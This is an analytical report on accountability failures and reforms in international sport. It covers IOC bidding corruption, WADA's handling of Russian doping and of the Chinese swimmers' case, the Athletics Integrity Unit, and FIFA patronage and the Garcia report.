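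The Executive Board, the IOC's small leadership group, originally appointed the ethics commission. The full membership has elected it since the IOC's *Olympic Agenda 2020* (2014), a package of 40 further reforms. The board can still shape the outcome. In 2017, for example, the IOC announced that the board had proposed Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, as chairman. The commission now has nine members, five of them outsiders, and cannot punish anyone itself. According to the IOC's *Ethics Commission* page, its recommendations go to the Executive Board through the IOC's president and remain confidential until the board has decided. The most serious cases go to the full membership. The commission therefore investigates members of the same body that elects it and rules on its recommendations.

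Its published decisions suggest that it usually acts after others have investigated. Between 2004 and 2006 the IOC provisionally suspended four members or honorary members after criminal proceedings had begun against them. One was Kim Un-yong, who had received only a warning in 1999. Another case began in 2004, when the BBC programme *Panorama* secretly filmed meetings with agents who offered to obtain votes for London's bid. The IOC then withdrew four agents' accreditation for the Athens Games. Three of them, Mahmoud El-Farnawani, Muttaleb Ahmad and Gabor Komyathy, had appeared in the 1999 reports as paid consultants to the Salt Lake City or Sydney bids, but the IOC had done nothing to exclude them in the five years since.

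### Rio and Tokyo

In 2009 Rio de Janeiro won the vote to host the 2016 Games, beating Chicago, Tokyo and Madrid. In 2017 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that bribes had reached IOC members three days before the vote, and a Brazilian investigation followed, according to MyNorthwest's *Former Brazil Olympic boss sentenced to jail for corruption*. In 2021 a judge convicted Carlos Nuzman, the head of Brazil's Olympic committee and of the Rio bid, and sentenced him to more than 30 years in prison. The judge also convicted Sérgio Cabral, the former governor of Rio de Janeiro state. In 2024 a higher court annulled both convictions because the judge had lacked jurisdiction, Reuters' *Brazil's court annuls Nuzman, Cabral sentence over Rio 2016 corruption* (2024) reported. The higher court did not clear either man on the evidence.

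The Tokyo case concerns two payments to Black Tidings, a Singapore consultancy, totaling 2.8 million Singapore dollars (about $2 million) and labeled "Tokyo 2020 Olympic Game Bid". According to Courthouse News, French prosecutors learned that the transfers were made in July and October 2013, before and after the September vote. The account apparently belonged to a friend of Papa Massata Diack, whose father Lamine was an IOC member and ran world athletics. A panel of three lawyers set up by the Japanese Olympic Committee found no evidence of bribery (UrduPoint, 2016), and the younger Diack denied receiving the money. French prosecutors nevertheless pursued the bid's leader, Tsunekazu Takeda, also an influential IOC member, according to The National's *Japan's Olympic chief faces corruption charges over Tokyo's 2020 bid*. No conviction over the Tokyo vote is publicly known. The younger Diack's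 appeal trial in Paris, which AFP's *Russian doping and corruption in athletics* (2026) announced in March 2026, concerned doping cover-ups.

The courts have therefore not finally established that either city bought votes, but the two cases still show how little the 1999 reforms helped the IOC find out whether they had. Euronews (2016) reported that a doping inquiry had come across a statement that Japan had paid, but had not pursued it because it was outside the inquiry's remit. The IOC said then that it had seen "no evidence" of bribery in either contest and would act on what prosecutors gave it. It had no power to seize bank records, but it could have required bidders to account for every consultant they paid. The ban on visits seems to have worked against the abuse it targeted, since no comparable pattern of holidays and medical care has come to light, but it could not prevent a transfer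 to a consultancy abroad.

### Fewer votes to buy

The IOC has since changed how it chooses hosts. Few cities still wanted to bid by the mid-2010s, and the 2014 reforms began the bidding process with an invitation to discuss plans. Under further changes made in 2019, specialist commissions talk privately with interested hosts, the Executive Board picks a preferred one, and the members usually vote on that candidate alone. Brisbane won the 2032 Games this way. In November 2023 the board named Salt Lake City as its choice for 2034 (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2023), and the members approved it the following year.

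A bidder gains little by bribing a hundred members who have only one candidate to vote on. But the change moved the real decision to a much smaller group that deliberates in private, so a bidder has more to gain by bribing each person in it. It also increased the leaders' control over the members. Kirsty Coventry became president in June 2025 and paused the process that month for a review, after members had asked for a larger part in it. Letting members choose between candidates again would restore the incentive to bribe them.

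The limit on the president's time in office has held up best. Samaranch served 21 years, but his two successors each left after 12. Some members had urged the second, Thomas Bach, to seek a rule change so he could stay. The rule is clear and easy to check. The membership rules have changed less than the 1999 categories imply. The IOC screens candidates through an election commission and its Executive Board before the members vote, and its president can propose three of the athlete members. Nelson and Cottrell judged in 2015 that renewable terms, the age limit and elected athletes had not made the IOC responsive or accountable.

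Coventry's programme, "Fit for the Future", includes a $10,000 grant for every eligible Olympian from the 2026 Winter Games onwards. 3 Wire Sports' *Global sport at a turning point*, an opinion piece from July 2026, welcomes the grant but argues that athletes still have at best a token voice. No independent body regulates the IOC's and FIFA's commercial operations, and the piece calls for one, citing criminal convictions for rigging contracts at the Tokyo Games.

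### How the IOC replaced boxing's federation

The IOC has been tougher on another private body than on itself. The International Boxing Association (IBA), long known as AIBA, governed Olympic boxing because the IOC recognised it. In 2012 the IOC's ethics commission dealt with allegations by the BBC's *Newsnight* against the federation, which kept its recognition. Disputes over judging at the 2016 Games followed, along with worries about the federation's finances and leadership. In 2019 the IOC suspended recognition and organised the boxing at the next two Summer Games itself. In June 2023 IOC members voted 69 to 1 to withdraw recognition, citing failings in governance, finance and judging. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected the IBA's appeal in 2024.

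A rival federation, World Boxing, had started in 2023. Nearly 80 national federations had joined World Boxing by February 2025, when the IOC provisionally recognised it. The next month the IOC's members put boxing on the programme for the 2028 Games.

This worked because national federations needed a route to the Olympics for their boxers, and only the IOC could offer one. The IOC could also stage the tournaments without the IBA, so it could punish officials without punishing athletes. Removal still took four years from the suspension, partly because money from the Russian energy company Gazprom let the IBA survive without Olympic income. The IOC would have far less power over FIFA, whose World Cup matters more to footballers than an Olympic medal. No higher body can withdraw recognition from the IOC itself.

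## Anti-doping: a body shared by governments and sport, 1998 to 2026

According to Geeraert and Drieskens (2020), *The dynamics of de-delegation*, governments have taken rule-making power away from international sports bodies only once. In 1999 governments obtained half the seats in a new World Anti-Doping Agency, and the IOC and the federations lost the right to set doping rules alone. After most other scandals in sport, governments settled for promises of better self-regulation.

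### How sport lost sole control of doping rules

In July 1998, shortly before the Tour de France, French customs officers stopped a car belonging to Festina, a leading cycling team, and found it full of banned drugs. Police then uncovered systematic doping in the race. Samaranch, the IOC's president, told a Spanish newspaper that the list of banned substances should be much shorter. In August the IOC announced a world conference on doping for February 1999, where it hoped governments would support a new agency led by the IOC.

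Scandal alone does not explain why governments refused, since they had tolerated other scandals. Geeraert and Drieskens treat governments as principals and sports bodies as their agents, and argue that governments take power back only if five conditions hold in sequence. They tested this argument on doping and on match-fixing, for which no comparable agency exists, using documents, earlier research and 19 interviews.

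| Condition | Doping, 1998–99 | Match-fixing, since the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| The private body's conduct costs governments a great deal | The Tour scandal exposed how little sport's own controls caught | Governments think the IOC and some large federations take the problem seriously |
| Governments blame the body itself | The Salt Lake City bribes and Samaranch's attitude discredited the IOC's leaders | Few officials trust the federations, but they do not connect this with match-fixing |
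| The body fails to repair itself in time | The IOC set up its reform commission a month after the conference | The IOC invested early in betting monitoring, education and work with Interpol |
| Somebody proposes a workable alternative | France proposed a board shared equally with sport | Some experts proposed an agency, but no government took up the idea |
| Every government able to block the plan accepts it | European governments, the United States and others agreed by June 1999 | The question never arose |

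Much of the pressure on the IOC in 1999 came from a few politicians. Barry McCaffrey, who directed drug policy at the White House, lobbied other governments for public control of the agency. His motives were mixed, since the Salt Lake City scandal had embarrassed the United States and American commercial interests wanted to limit the IOC's authority in their market. At the conference, Otto Schily, Germany's interior minister, called for Samaranch to resign. Tony Banks, the British sports minister, privately urged delegates to unite against the IOC's plan.

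Yet no government wanted to run the agency without sport. Banks had suggested giving it to the United Nations, but even committed governments would not pay the whole cost, and some doubted they had jurisdiction over sports bodies. France therefore took the IOC's detailed proposal and changed who would control the agency, giving governments half the seats. The IOC accepted on condition that governments also paid half the costs. WADA was founded on 10 November 1999.

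The five-step account explains the timing well. A year later, the IOC could have pointed to its 1999 reforms, and governments might have accepted its leadership. The account is less secure as a general theory, because two cases cannot show that all five conditions are necessary. The match-fixing case is also more worrying than the theory suggests, because a private body can apparently keep its authority by making a visible effort that nobody can assess. Geeraert and Drieskens found little evidence that the IOC's measures against match-fixing work very well, and governments had no clear view of what sport should be doing.

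### Who writes the rules, tests, charges and judges

WADA is a Swiss foundation with headquarters in Montreal. Casini describes a Foundation Board as its highest body, with a smaller Executive Committee below it, and governments and sport have equal numbers on both. Geeraert and Drieskens nevertheless think that sport controls WADA in practice, because sport's officials know the subject better and governments want different things.

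WADA's main instrument is the World Anti-Doping Code, which took effect in 2004 and whose latest revision applies from January 2027. Under its central principle, strict liability, a banned substance in an athlete's sample is a violation even if the athlete did not mean to take it. Intent and fault affect only the penalty. Sports bodies sign the Code, and a federation that rejects it loses its place in the Olympics.

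Governments could not sign a private foundation's rulebook, so in 2005 they adopted a convention through UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. More than 190 states have joined. They commit to the Code's principles, but the convention does not make the Code itself binding international law. The convention also endorses equal funding of WADA by governments and sport, but sets no penalty for states that do not pay.

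WADA itself carries out few of the tasks that decide an athlete's fate.

| Task | Who usually does it | WADA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting samples | National anti-doping organisations, international federations and event organisers | Sets standards and monitors compliance |
| Analysing samples | Accredited laboratories | Grants and withdraws accreditation |
| Charging an athlete | The organisation that ordered the test | Can appeal against a decision not to charge |
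| Judging the case | A national or federation tribunal, or the Court of Arbitration for Sport | Can appeal to that court, whose own independence is disputed |

Since 2018 many federations have handed their testing to the International Testing Agency (ITA), a foundation the IOC helped create and fund. Parts of the anti-doping community mistrusted the agency at first, according to minutes it published (ITA, 2026). The minutes also record nearly 40 cooperation agreements with national and regional anti-doping organisations.

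This division of labour leaves a serious gap, because the national agency that first decides whether to charge a country's athletes often depends on a government that wants medals. WADA can appeal the agency's decision or declare the agency non-compliant with the Code, but only if it finds out that something is wrong. A country whose agency is declared non-compliant may lose the right to fly its flag at the Games or to host them.

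### What WADA knew about Russia

Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, RUSADA, told WADA officials at the Vancouver Winter Olympics in February 2010 that his agency was helping athletes to dope. By his account, he sent WADA about 200 emails and 50 letters over the next three years. In December 2012 Darya Pishchalnikova, a Russian discus thrower, also emailed WADA, describing organised doping. The New York Times later reported that WADA opened no inquiry and forwarded her email to Russian sports officials. A few months after she sent it, the Russian athletics federation banned her for ten years for a second doping offence.

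WADA argued in its defence that the Code gave it no power to run its own investigations until January 2015, and that passing on Stepanov's information would have put him in danger. The first argument has merit, because governments and sport had designed WADA to set standards and given it little capacity to investigate. The second is hard to reconcile with what happened to Pishchalnikova's email. WADA's chief investigator, Jack Robertson, eventually put Stepanov and his wife Yuliya, a runner, in touch with the German broadcaster ARD. Its documentary appeared in December 2014, almost five years after Stepanov first approached WADA.

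Once the story was public, WADA acted quickly. It appointed a commission that month under Richard Pound, its first president, who had also led the IOC's inquiry into Salt Lake City. The commission reported in November 2015 that Russian athletics had a deeply rooted culture of cheating. The head of the Moscow laboratory, Grigory Rodchenkov, had destroyed 1,417 samples shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant in the same month as the report.

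Rodchenkov left for the United States, and in May 2016 he told The New York Times how the Russian security service had helped him swap athletes' urine at the 2014 Sochi Winter Olympics. WADA hired Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, who confirmed the main allegations within two months. McLaren's second report, in December 2016, found that more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it.

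WADA could not exclude Russia from the Olympics by itself. It urged the IOC to bar the whole team from the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro, but the IOC let each sport's federation decide, and about 270 Russians competed.

WADA divided further over when to readmit RUSADA. Its published conditions required Russia to accept McLaren's findings publicly and to hand over the Moscow laboratory's data and samples. On 20 September 2018 the Executive Committee voted nine to two, with one abstention, to reinstate RUSADA, although Russia had not yet fully met either condition. The committee accepted a letter in which the sports ministry endorsed a milder IOC report, and set deadlines of 31 December for the data and June 2019 for the samples. Athletes' groups and many national agencies objected that WADA had changed its own terms under pressure.

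WADA's leaders replied, with some justification, that a stalemate would never have produced the data. Russia missed the December deadline, but WADA's team copied the data in January 2019, and by WADA's count the material led to about 200 sanctions against Russian athletes. However, somebody in Moscow had deleted and altered records before the handover and planted messages meant to incriminate Rodchenkov. In December 2019 WADA's Executive Committee imposed four years of sanctions.

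RUSADA contested them, and on 17 December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut the period to two years. The judges accepted that the Russian authorities had manipulated the data, but reduced the penalty on grounds of proportionality, partly to encourage younger Russian athletes to join clean international sport. They also dropped WADA's requirement that athletes show they had no connection with the scheme. A Russian team without its flag or anthem won 71 medals at the Tokyo Olympics the following summer.

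The IOC's conduct before Rio fits the description of capture by sport, but WADA's silence between 2010 and 2014 had more mundane causes. Although WADA had a witness inside the Russian anti-doping agency, it had no mandate to investigate, few investigators, and a habit of sending complaints back to the country concerned. Giving governments half the seats did not fix these problems, especially as Russia's was one of the governments WADA served.

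### Independent seats at WADA

Craig Reedie, WADA's president from 2014 to 2019, was an IOC member throughout and one of its vice-presidents until 2016. In April 2015, while Pound's commission was investigating Russia, he emailed the Russian sports ministry to say that WADA did not intend to harm his relationship with the minister, Vitaly Mutko. No evidence shows that Reedie obstructed the inquiry, but someone with duties to both bodies could hardly convince athletes that WADA would defy the IOC.

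In November 2018 WADA's Foundation Board agreed that future presidents and vice-presidents should be independent of sport and government. It also created two independent voting seats on the Executive Committee and a committee to vet candidates. Later reforms gave athletes and national anti-doping organisations places in WADA's governance. Witold Bańka, who became president in January 2020, had been Poland's sports minister until shortly before, so the standard did not exclude recent politicians. He is still in office, and the board will choose a successor in 2028.

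Two independent members cannot outvote either governments or sport, but they can settle a question on which the two sides disagree. They are much less useful on matters that neither side is monitoring. WADA's staff decide whether to appeal individual doping cases, and one such decision led to the reformed agency's first big test.

### The 23 Chinese swimmers

At a national swimming competition in Shijiazhuang, China, at the start of 2021, 28 of 60 urine samples tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug. The positive samples came from 23 swimmers, and the concentrations were very low, between 0.1 and 1.7 billionths of a gram per millilitre. *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024) describes what followed.

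The laboratory in Beijing did not report the results until mid-March, more than 70 days after the tests. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, told WADA about the positive results on 16 March and wrote again in April. On 31 May it sent a draft decision and asked for comments, then sent a reminder a week later. WADA offered no comments, in line with what it called its consistent practice of waiting for a final decision.

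That decision, which arrived on 15 June, cleared all 23 swimmers on the ground that they had unknowingly eaten contaminated food at their hotel. Chinese authorities had taken 910 samples there and found traces of the drug on seasoning trolleys, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. They never found its source. They had searched more than two months after the competition, when the hotel had already closed and reopened.

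Olivier Rabin, WADA's senior science director, calculated that the swimmers would have had to swallow a few micrograms of the drug, which seemed high for contamination. A colleague also found the explanation hard to believe. But neither could rule it out, and the outside lawyers WADA consulted thought an appeal had little chance. The international swimming federation lodged a precautionary appeal on 14 July and withdrew it a week later. WADA closed the case internally on 31 July, four days before its own deadline. By then, two of the swimmers, Zhang Yufei and Wang Shun, had won gold medals in Tokyo.

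CHINADA did not announce the case because it had found no violation. The public learned of it only in April 2024, when The New York Times and ARD reported it. Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case* put the delay at more than two and a half years.

Within days of the reports, WADA's director general contacted Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud. WADA asked him whether it had shown bias towards China and whether its decision not to appeal had been reasonable. WADA published his conclusions in September 2024. He had found no sign of favouritism or interference, and he considered the decision reasonable.

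Cottier based his reasoning on the burden of proof. He argued that to challenge the contamination theory, WADA needed another explanation at least as plausible and evidence of equal weight, and that it had only doubts. A pharmacology expert he consulted found every hypothesis in the Chinese decision possible. The expert ruled out a full therapeutic dose during the competition but could not rule out deliberate use in the weeks before it.

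The main question is whether WADA should have had to disprove the explanation for the positive tests. Under strict liability, an athlete who tests positive has to explain how the substance entered their body. Cottier's legal expert concluded that CHINADA had fundamentally violated the rules by never formally notifying the swimmers, and that it should have provisionally suspended them while it investigated. Cottier acknowledged that the positive tests had created a presumption of guilt, which the swimmers never had to rebut. CHINADA's departure from the rules therefore shifted the burden of proof from the athletes to WADA.

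In a later case, a Russian tribunal accepted that the figure skater Kamila Valieva had ingested the same drug by accident. WADA appealed, and in January 2024 the court banned her for four years. Contamination was more believable in the swimmers' case because 23 athletes from several provinces fell under suspicion at once, nearly all after staying in the same hotel. But this does not explain why WADA let CHINADA skip the notices and suspensions without comment, a silence that Cottier called hardly compatible with WADA's role as the guardian of procedure.

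He was also scathing about WADA's records. The file consisted of email chains with no minutes, numbering or formal decision, and he concluded that in effect no file existed. WADA's investigations department played no part in the 2021 analysis.

The review's trustworthiness depends partly on how it was set up. WADA chose the investigator and wrote the questions, and its staff extracted the documents he worked from. Ross Wenzel, who sorted some of those files, had advised WADA on the case in 2021 as an outside lawyer and had since become its general counsel. Cottier did ask forensic specialists at the University of Lausanne to check the material. They searched more widely and found additional documents, but judged that nothing of consequence was missing. This makes outright concealment unlikely, but the questions WADA set were still narrow, and Cottier said plainly that he was not deciding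 whether the swimmers had doped.

*Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA's Full Cottier Report* called for a new investigation, with neutral third parties choosing its scope and the investigator. Tygart runs the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), which WADA monitors, so he is not neutral either, but his proposal is still sound. The Associated Press article *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* (2024) reported that the review cleared WADA's handling of the case but criticised its disregard of key rules.

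*Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine* (2024), WADA's own account, led with the findings in its favour. But WADA also set up a working group on the criticisms, and *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024) records that the Executive Committee unanimously approved recommendations in five areas.

A government that helps oversee WADA can also have an interest in the outcome of a case, as China did in the swimmers' case. On 16 June 2021, the day after CHINADA's decision arrived, WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, spoke by telephone with China's vice-minister of sports about the Beijing laboratory. The vice-minister, who was also a member of WADA's Foundation Board, raised the swimmers' case and offered to answer questions through CHINADA. Cottier found nothing improper in WADA's handling of the case, and the call may have been innocent.

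### The unpaid American dues

The United States has paid WADA nothing for three years. According to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), it withheld $3.62 million for 2024 under President Biden, then $3.84 million for 2025 and $3.96 million for 2026 under President Trump. It now owes $11,425,221. The dispute concerns the swimmers and WADA's earlier response to Russian doping.

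WADA's 2027 budget is 8.5 per cent larger than its 2026 budget, so the 2026 budget was about $52 million. The American dues for 2026 were between 7 and 8 per cent of that total, or roughly 15 per cent of the governments' half. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so if it declined to match the missing American money, WADA's loss could double to almost $8 million a year.

The effects are already visible. WADA ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024, and it has since cut research funding, left posts vacant and moved meetings online. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reported that WADA's risk committee now regards finances as the agency's biggest risk. Russia has not paid either, though it blames sanctions and says a Luxembourg bank may have frozen its 2023 contribution. By September 2026 WADA had received 88 per cent of that year's government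 dues.

On one reading, the United States is enforcing accountability. Withholding money is the fiscal mechanism on Grant and Keohane's list, and one of the few penalties a single government can apply without persuading other governments. The American complaint is based on published rules, and Cottier's review confirmed that CHINADA broke some of them. American officials have also asked for an outside audit of WADA, which is reasonable because WADA chose its own investigator. The policy does not look like one president's whim, since two administrations that agreed on little else both refused to pay.

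The other reading is that a rich government is using its money to get its way. WADA's critics in Washington say less about the American college and professional leagues that do not follow the Code. The United States also joined the UNESCO convention, which endorses equal funding, and in September 2026 it opposed a measure that would make testing more independent.

In June, *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that a WADA working group had proposed keeping host-country agencies out of planning tests and choosing which athletes to test. The measure addresses the problem exposed at Sochi, where the host country controlled the laboratory. The next Summer Games are in Los Angeles, so USADA will be the first host agency affected at a Summer Olympics. Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite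 US opposition* (2026) reported that the White House drug policy director, Sara Carter, asked the IOC's president to have IOC representatives vote against the change, arguing that it would raise costs and complicate the organisers' work. WADA's Executive Committee approved it unanimously.

The cost objection may be sincere, since Niggli acknowledged that others had raised it too. But it is awkward for a government to withhold dues in the name of independent oversight and then lobby against a more independent system at its own Games. The refusal to pay looks more like enforcement than the later lobbying does. A fair test of enforcement would be whether Washington has named specific conditions, would pay once WADA met them, and would accept the same conditions for itself.

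Non-payment has worked poorly as a sanction so far. The United States automatically lost its seat on the Executive Committee over the 2024 debt, so it had to ask the IOC to vote on its behalf. WADA's leaders have kept their posts and raised the budget, while researchers have lost grants. The IOC also retaliated when it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, by adding a clause that lets it withdraw the Games if American authorities undermine WADA's authority. It used the Games to protect WADA from a government's investigators, much as FIFA had used the World Cup to protect national associations.

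WADA's board met in Kazakhstan on 26 November 2026 and approved the $56.3 million budget with the American debt unresolved. It also agreed to open a competition in 2027 to host WADA's headquarters, which may move from Montreal.

### Athletics and its separate integrity unit

The Russian scandal also exposed corruption at the top of an international federation. Lamine Diack, who led world athletics from 1999 to 2015, took money to delay or hide the cases of Russian athletes suspected of doping. French prosecutors put the payments at about €3.45 million. In September 2020 a Paris court convicted him of corruption and breach of trust and sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended. He died in December 2021 with his appeal pending.

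The marathon runner Liliya Shobukhova paid about €450,000 to avoid a ban. When she was banned anyway, Black Tidings, the Singapore consultancy that Tokyo's Olympic bidders had also paid, sent her back €300,000. The court also convicted Gabriel Dollé, the federation's former anti-doping director. The people who received the evidence against athletes could profit from suppressing it.

Diack's successor, Sebastian Coe, persuaded the members to take that power away from the leadership. The Athletics Integrity Unit began work in April 2017, with its own board and staff. It tests international-level athletes, investigates them and brings charges. It also handles bribery, betting and other misconduct. A separate tribunal hears the cases. The first chairman of the unit's board, David Howman, had been WADA's director general when Stepanov was writing to the agency.

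The unit started with far more money than most federations spend on this work. In 2016 the federation said it would double its anti-doping spending to $8 million a year, about a seventh of WADA's 2027 budget. Race organisers, athletes' managers and shoe companies help pay for testing elite road runners. In 2022 the Kenyan government promised $25 million over five years for anti-doping work, after a run of positive tests raised the prospect of a national ban.

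The size of the unit's caseload is hard to interpret, because more testing produces more cases even if doping stays the same. But patterns among the cases can point investigators to a particular group of doctors or suppliers. In October 2022, for example, the unit reported that ten Kenyan athletes had tested positive for the drug triamcinolone acetonide since the previous year, compared with two athletes from all other countries combined.

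The Athletics Integrity Unit's choice of targets is better evidence of its independence. In 2020 it charged Christian Coleman, the American world champion over 100 metres, for missing tests, and he missed the Tokyo Olympics. It had already charged the president of Russia's athletics federation, Dmitry Shlyakhtin, and several colleagues with helping the high jumper Danil Lysenko to excuse missed tests with forged documents. The Russian federation admitted the offence, and World Athletics, as the international federation is now called, fined it $10 million, half of it suspended. Under Diack, officials had sold protection to Russian athletes, but his successors let the unit pursue the president of a national federation that had a vote in their congress.

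World Athletics' rules bar its leaders from interfering in individual cases, but the federation remains the unit's main funder, and its congress can rewrite the constitution that protects the unit. Coe has supported the unit since its creation, so nobody yet knows how it would fare under a president who wanted it to fail or whom it had to investigate.

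## Why oversight of FIFA failed, 1974 to 2015

FIFA's congress can vote out a president, and it did so in 1974, when João Havelange of Brazil defeated the incumbent, Sir Stanley Rous of England. No sitting president has lost an election since. Havelange stayed for 24 years and his successor, Sepp Blatter, for 17. The member associations re-elected both men despite newspaper reports of scandals during their presidencies.

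### Voters who depend on the president's grants

Each member association has one vote in the congress, so Montserrat, a Caribbean island with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, has as many votes as Germany. A candidate can therefore win with the support of small, poor associations, which need money far more than the large ones do.

FIFA's leadership also distributes its money. In 2011, according to Pielke, the basic allocation to FIFA's 208 members was just over $50 million, or about $250,000 each. FIFA had committed another $160 million a year for the leadership to distribute at its discretion. The basic allocation buys little loyalty, because an association receives it whoever wins the presidency. But a president can reward friends with discretionary money and delay opponents' applications for it.

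If bribery cost FIFA $100 million over ten years, each member's share of the loss would be about $48,000 a year. Discretionary grants averaged nearly $770,000. An association that would lose even a tenth of its grant by complaining is better off keeping quiet, especially since its single vote will rarely change the result. Morrow, in *FIFA and the ugly side of the beautiful game* (2014), called this kind of arrangement circular, because the associations that gain most from the World Cup's income elect the officials who share it out.

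Grants are not corrupt in themselves, since poor associations need pitches and coaches, and voters everywhere reward politicians who provide such things. The grants become patronage when the leader decides who gets them and nobody can check how the recipients spend them. Pielke cites a report in The Guardian that FIFA paid some African associations in cash. He also cites a former FIFA official who doubted that many of the funded projects had cost as much as claimed.

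### From Havelange to Blatter

Havelange won his first election mostly through ordinary politics. Rous had refused to permanently exclude apartheid South Africa's white football association, which turned African members against him. Havelange visited nearly every member country, something no candidate had done before. His campaign promises, recounted in Tomlinson's *The supreme leader sails on* (2014), were to expand the World Cup from 16 teams to 24, create a youth championship, and help associations with equipment, stadiums and training, all of which he did.

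Havelange then won five re-elections unopposed. Favours could be personal as well as official. Worawi Makudi was a Thai member of the Executive Committee, the group of 24 that ran FIFA between congresses. He told Tomlinson that Havelange had offered to pay for a Thai coach to train in Brazil, and said that FIFA was always ready to help if it knew what you wanted.

Blatter joined FIFA in 1975 as its development officer, rose to general secretary and ran for president in 1998. His opponent, Lennart Johansson, led the European confederation, campaigned for openness and had the African confederation's support. Those two confederations contained about half of FIFA's members, but each member association cast its own vote, and Blatter, with Qatari backing, could court them one at a time. He won 111 to 80.

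In 2002 Blatter's general secretary, Michel Zen-Ruffinen, accused him of making improper payments and of writing off a $9 million loan to the confederation led by an ally, Jack Warner of Trinidad. Eleven of the 24 Executive Committee members filed a criminal complaint in Switzerland. The congress re-elected Blatter, and prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

Blatter's next serious challenger, Mohamed bin Hammam of Qatar, also used patronage. He withdrew from the 2011 election after allegations that Caribbean delegates had received cash in return for votes. FIFA suspended him, which left Blatter unopposed. The English association proposed postponing the election, which required 156 votes, three-quarters of the membership, but only 17 members voted for it. FIFA's rules made change difficult, but they hardly affected this result, because only 8 per cent of the members supported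 even a delay.

Vincent Cassell, one of the officials FIFA punished over the Caribbean money, remained head of Montserrat's association for years afterwards. ABC7 Los Angeles' *FIFA veta de por vida a 2 dirigentes por irregularidades financieras* (2026) reported that FIFA's judges had since banned him for life for financial misconduct.

### The ISL bribes

International Sport and Leisure (ISL), a marketing company founded by Havelange's ally Horst Dassler of Adidas, sold commercial rights to FIFA's tournaments until it collapsed in 2001. It also paid sports officials who could influence its contracts. In November 2010 the BBC's *Panorama* put the bribes at more than $100 million. Swiss court papers released in 2012 showed that Havelange had received at least CHF 1.5 million, and Ricardo Teixeira, the head of Brazilian football, at least CHF 12.7 million.

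Such kickbacks were apparently legal in Switzerland until 2006, so prosecutors in the canton of Zug could not charge the recipients with bribery. They instead investigated Havelange for embezzlement or disloyal management, on the theory that he had harmed FIFA. When they closed the case in 2010, Havelange was 94, had no Swiss criminal record and had repaid money.

Although FIFA was the injured party, it agreed to pay the Swiss authorities under a settlement that kept the details secret, and it dropped its objections to publication only in late 2011. As a result, its members went more than a year without being officially told which of their leaders had taken money. In 2013 FIFA's own ethics judge called Blatter's conduct in the affair clumsy but found no misconduct, and Havelange resigned as honorary president.

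### The votes for 2018 and 2022

At the time, the Executive Committee, not the congress, chose World Cup hosts. On 2 December 2010 it awarded the 2018 tournament to Russia and the 2022 tournament to Qatar. FIFA had suspended two of the committee's 24 members weeks earlier, after an undercover newspaper investigation, so 12 votes were enough to win.

Bidders could court these few voters without paying them. Tomlinson writes that Bayern Munich and the English national team both played in Malta before the vote on the 2006 World Cup. Germany and England were bidding, and Malta's football president, Josef Mifsud, was on the committee. A match like that helps a small association and makes the official who arranged it look good, so investigators can hardly prove that it was played in exchange for a vote.

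In 2020 American prosecutors alleged that Warner had received $5 million to vote for Russia and that South American committee members had been paid or offered money to vote for Qatar. Both countries denied wrongdoing, and no court is known to have convicted anyone of selling a vote for either tournament.

### Pieth's reform

After the 2011 election, Blatter proposed a council of advisers that would include the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the opera singer Plácido Domingo. FIFA then turned to a more suitable candidate, Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor and corruption expert. He wrote a paper on reform and became chairman of FIFA's Independent Governance Committee.

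The committee's independence was doubtful from the start. A Swiss newspaper revealed that FIFA had paid Pieth $128,000, plus $5,000 a day, for the paper, and that neither side had disclosed the payment. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, withdrew its representative. Pielke found that six of the committee's 12 members had direct financial ties to FIFA and that four others might have. He also found that the committee's recommendations were much weaker than those in Pieth's original paper.

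| Proposal | FIFA's response |
|---|---|
| Separate ethics investigators from ethics judges, with an outsider leading each group | Adopted in 2012 |
| An outsider to chair the audit committee | Adopted in 2012 |
| Central vetting of Executive Committee members | Weakened in 2013: confederations would vet their own |
| Outsiders on the Executive Committee | Refused |
| Publication of the leaders' pay | Refused |
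| Limits on age and terms in office | Postponed in 2013, and voted down by the congress in 2014 |

FIFA accepted new bodies to judge individual officials but rejected the measures that would have restricted its leadership as a whole. Pieth had asked FIFA not to cherry-pick from his proposals, and Blatter answered that "we cannot take the whole tree". Members who depended on the leadership, or hoped to join it, also had reasons to reject term limits.

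### The Garcia report

Under Pieth's reform, Michael Garcia, a former American prosecutor, became chief ethics investigator and Hans-Joachim Eckert, a German judge, became chief ethics judge. Garcia investigated the bidding for the 2018 and 2022 World Cups and delivered his report in September 2014. On 13 November, Eckert released a 42-page summary instead of the full report. He concluded in it that the irregularities were not serious enough to reopen the votes.

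Garcia objected within hours that the summary misrepresented his facts and conclusions. FIFA's appeal committee refused to hear his complaint, and he resigned in December. FIFA published the full report only in June 2017, after a German newspaper had obtained it. The report contained no proof that Russia or Qatar had bought the right to host, so Eckert's main conclusion was defensible. But it described favours and questionable payments in far more detail than the summary did, and it recorded that Garcia could not examine the Russian bid's computers because they no longer existed.

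Separating the investigator from the judge was sensible, but the rules also let the judge decide what the public saw. Garcia could establish facts that embarrassed FIFA, but he could not publish them or compel testimony from people outside football.

The airline Emirates and the electronics company Sony ended their sponsorship around this time. FIFA denied any connection with the dispute, and Emirates had already criticised FIFA's reforms in 2012. The sponsors' departure did not remove Blatter from office or get the report published.

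### Pielke's assessment and forecast

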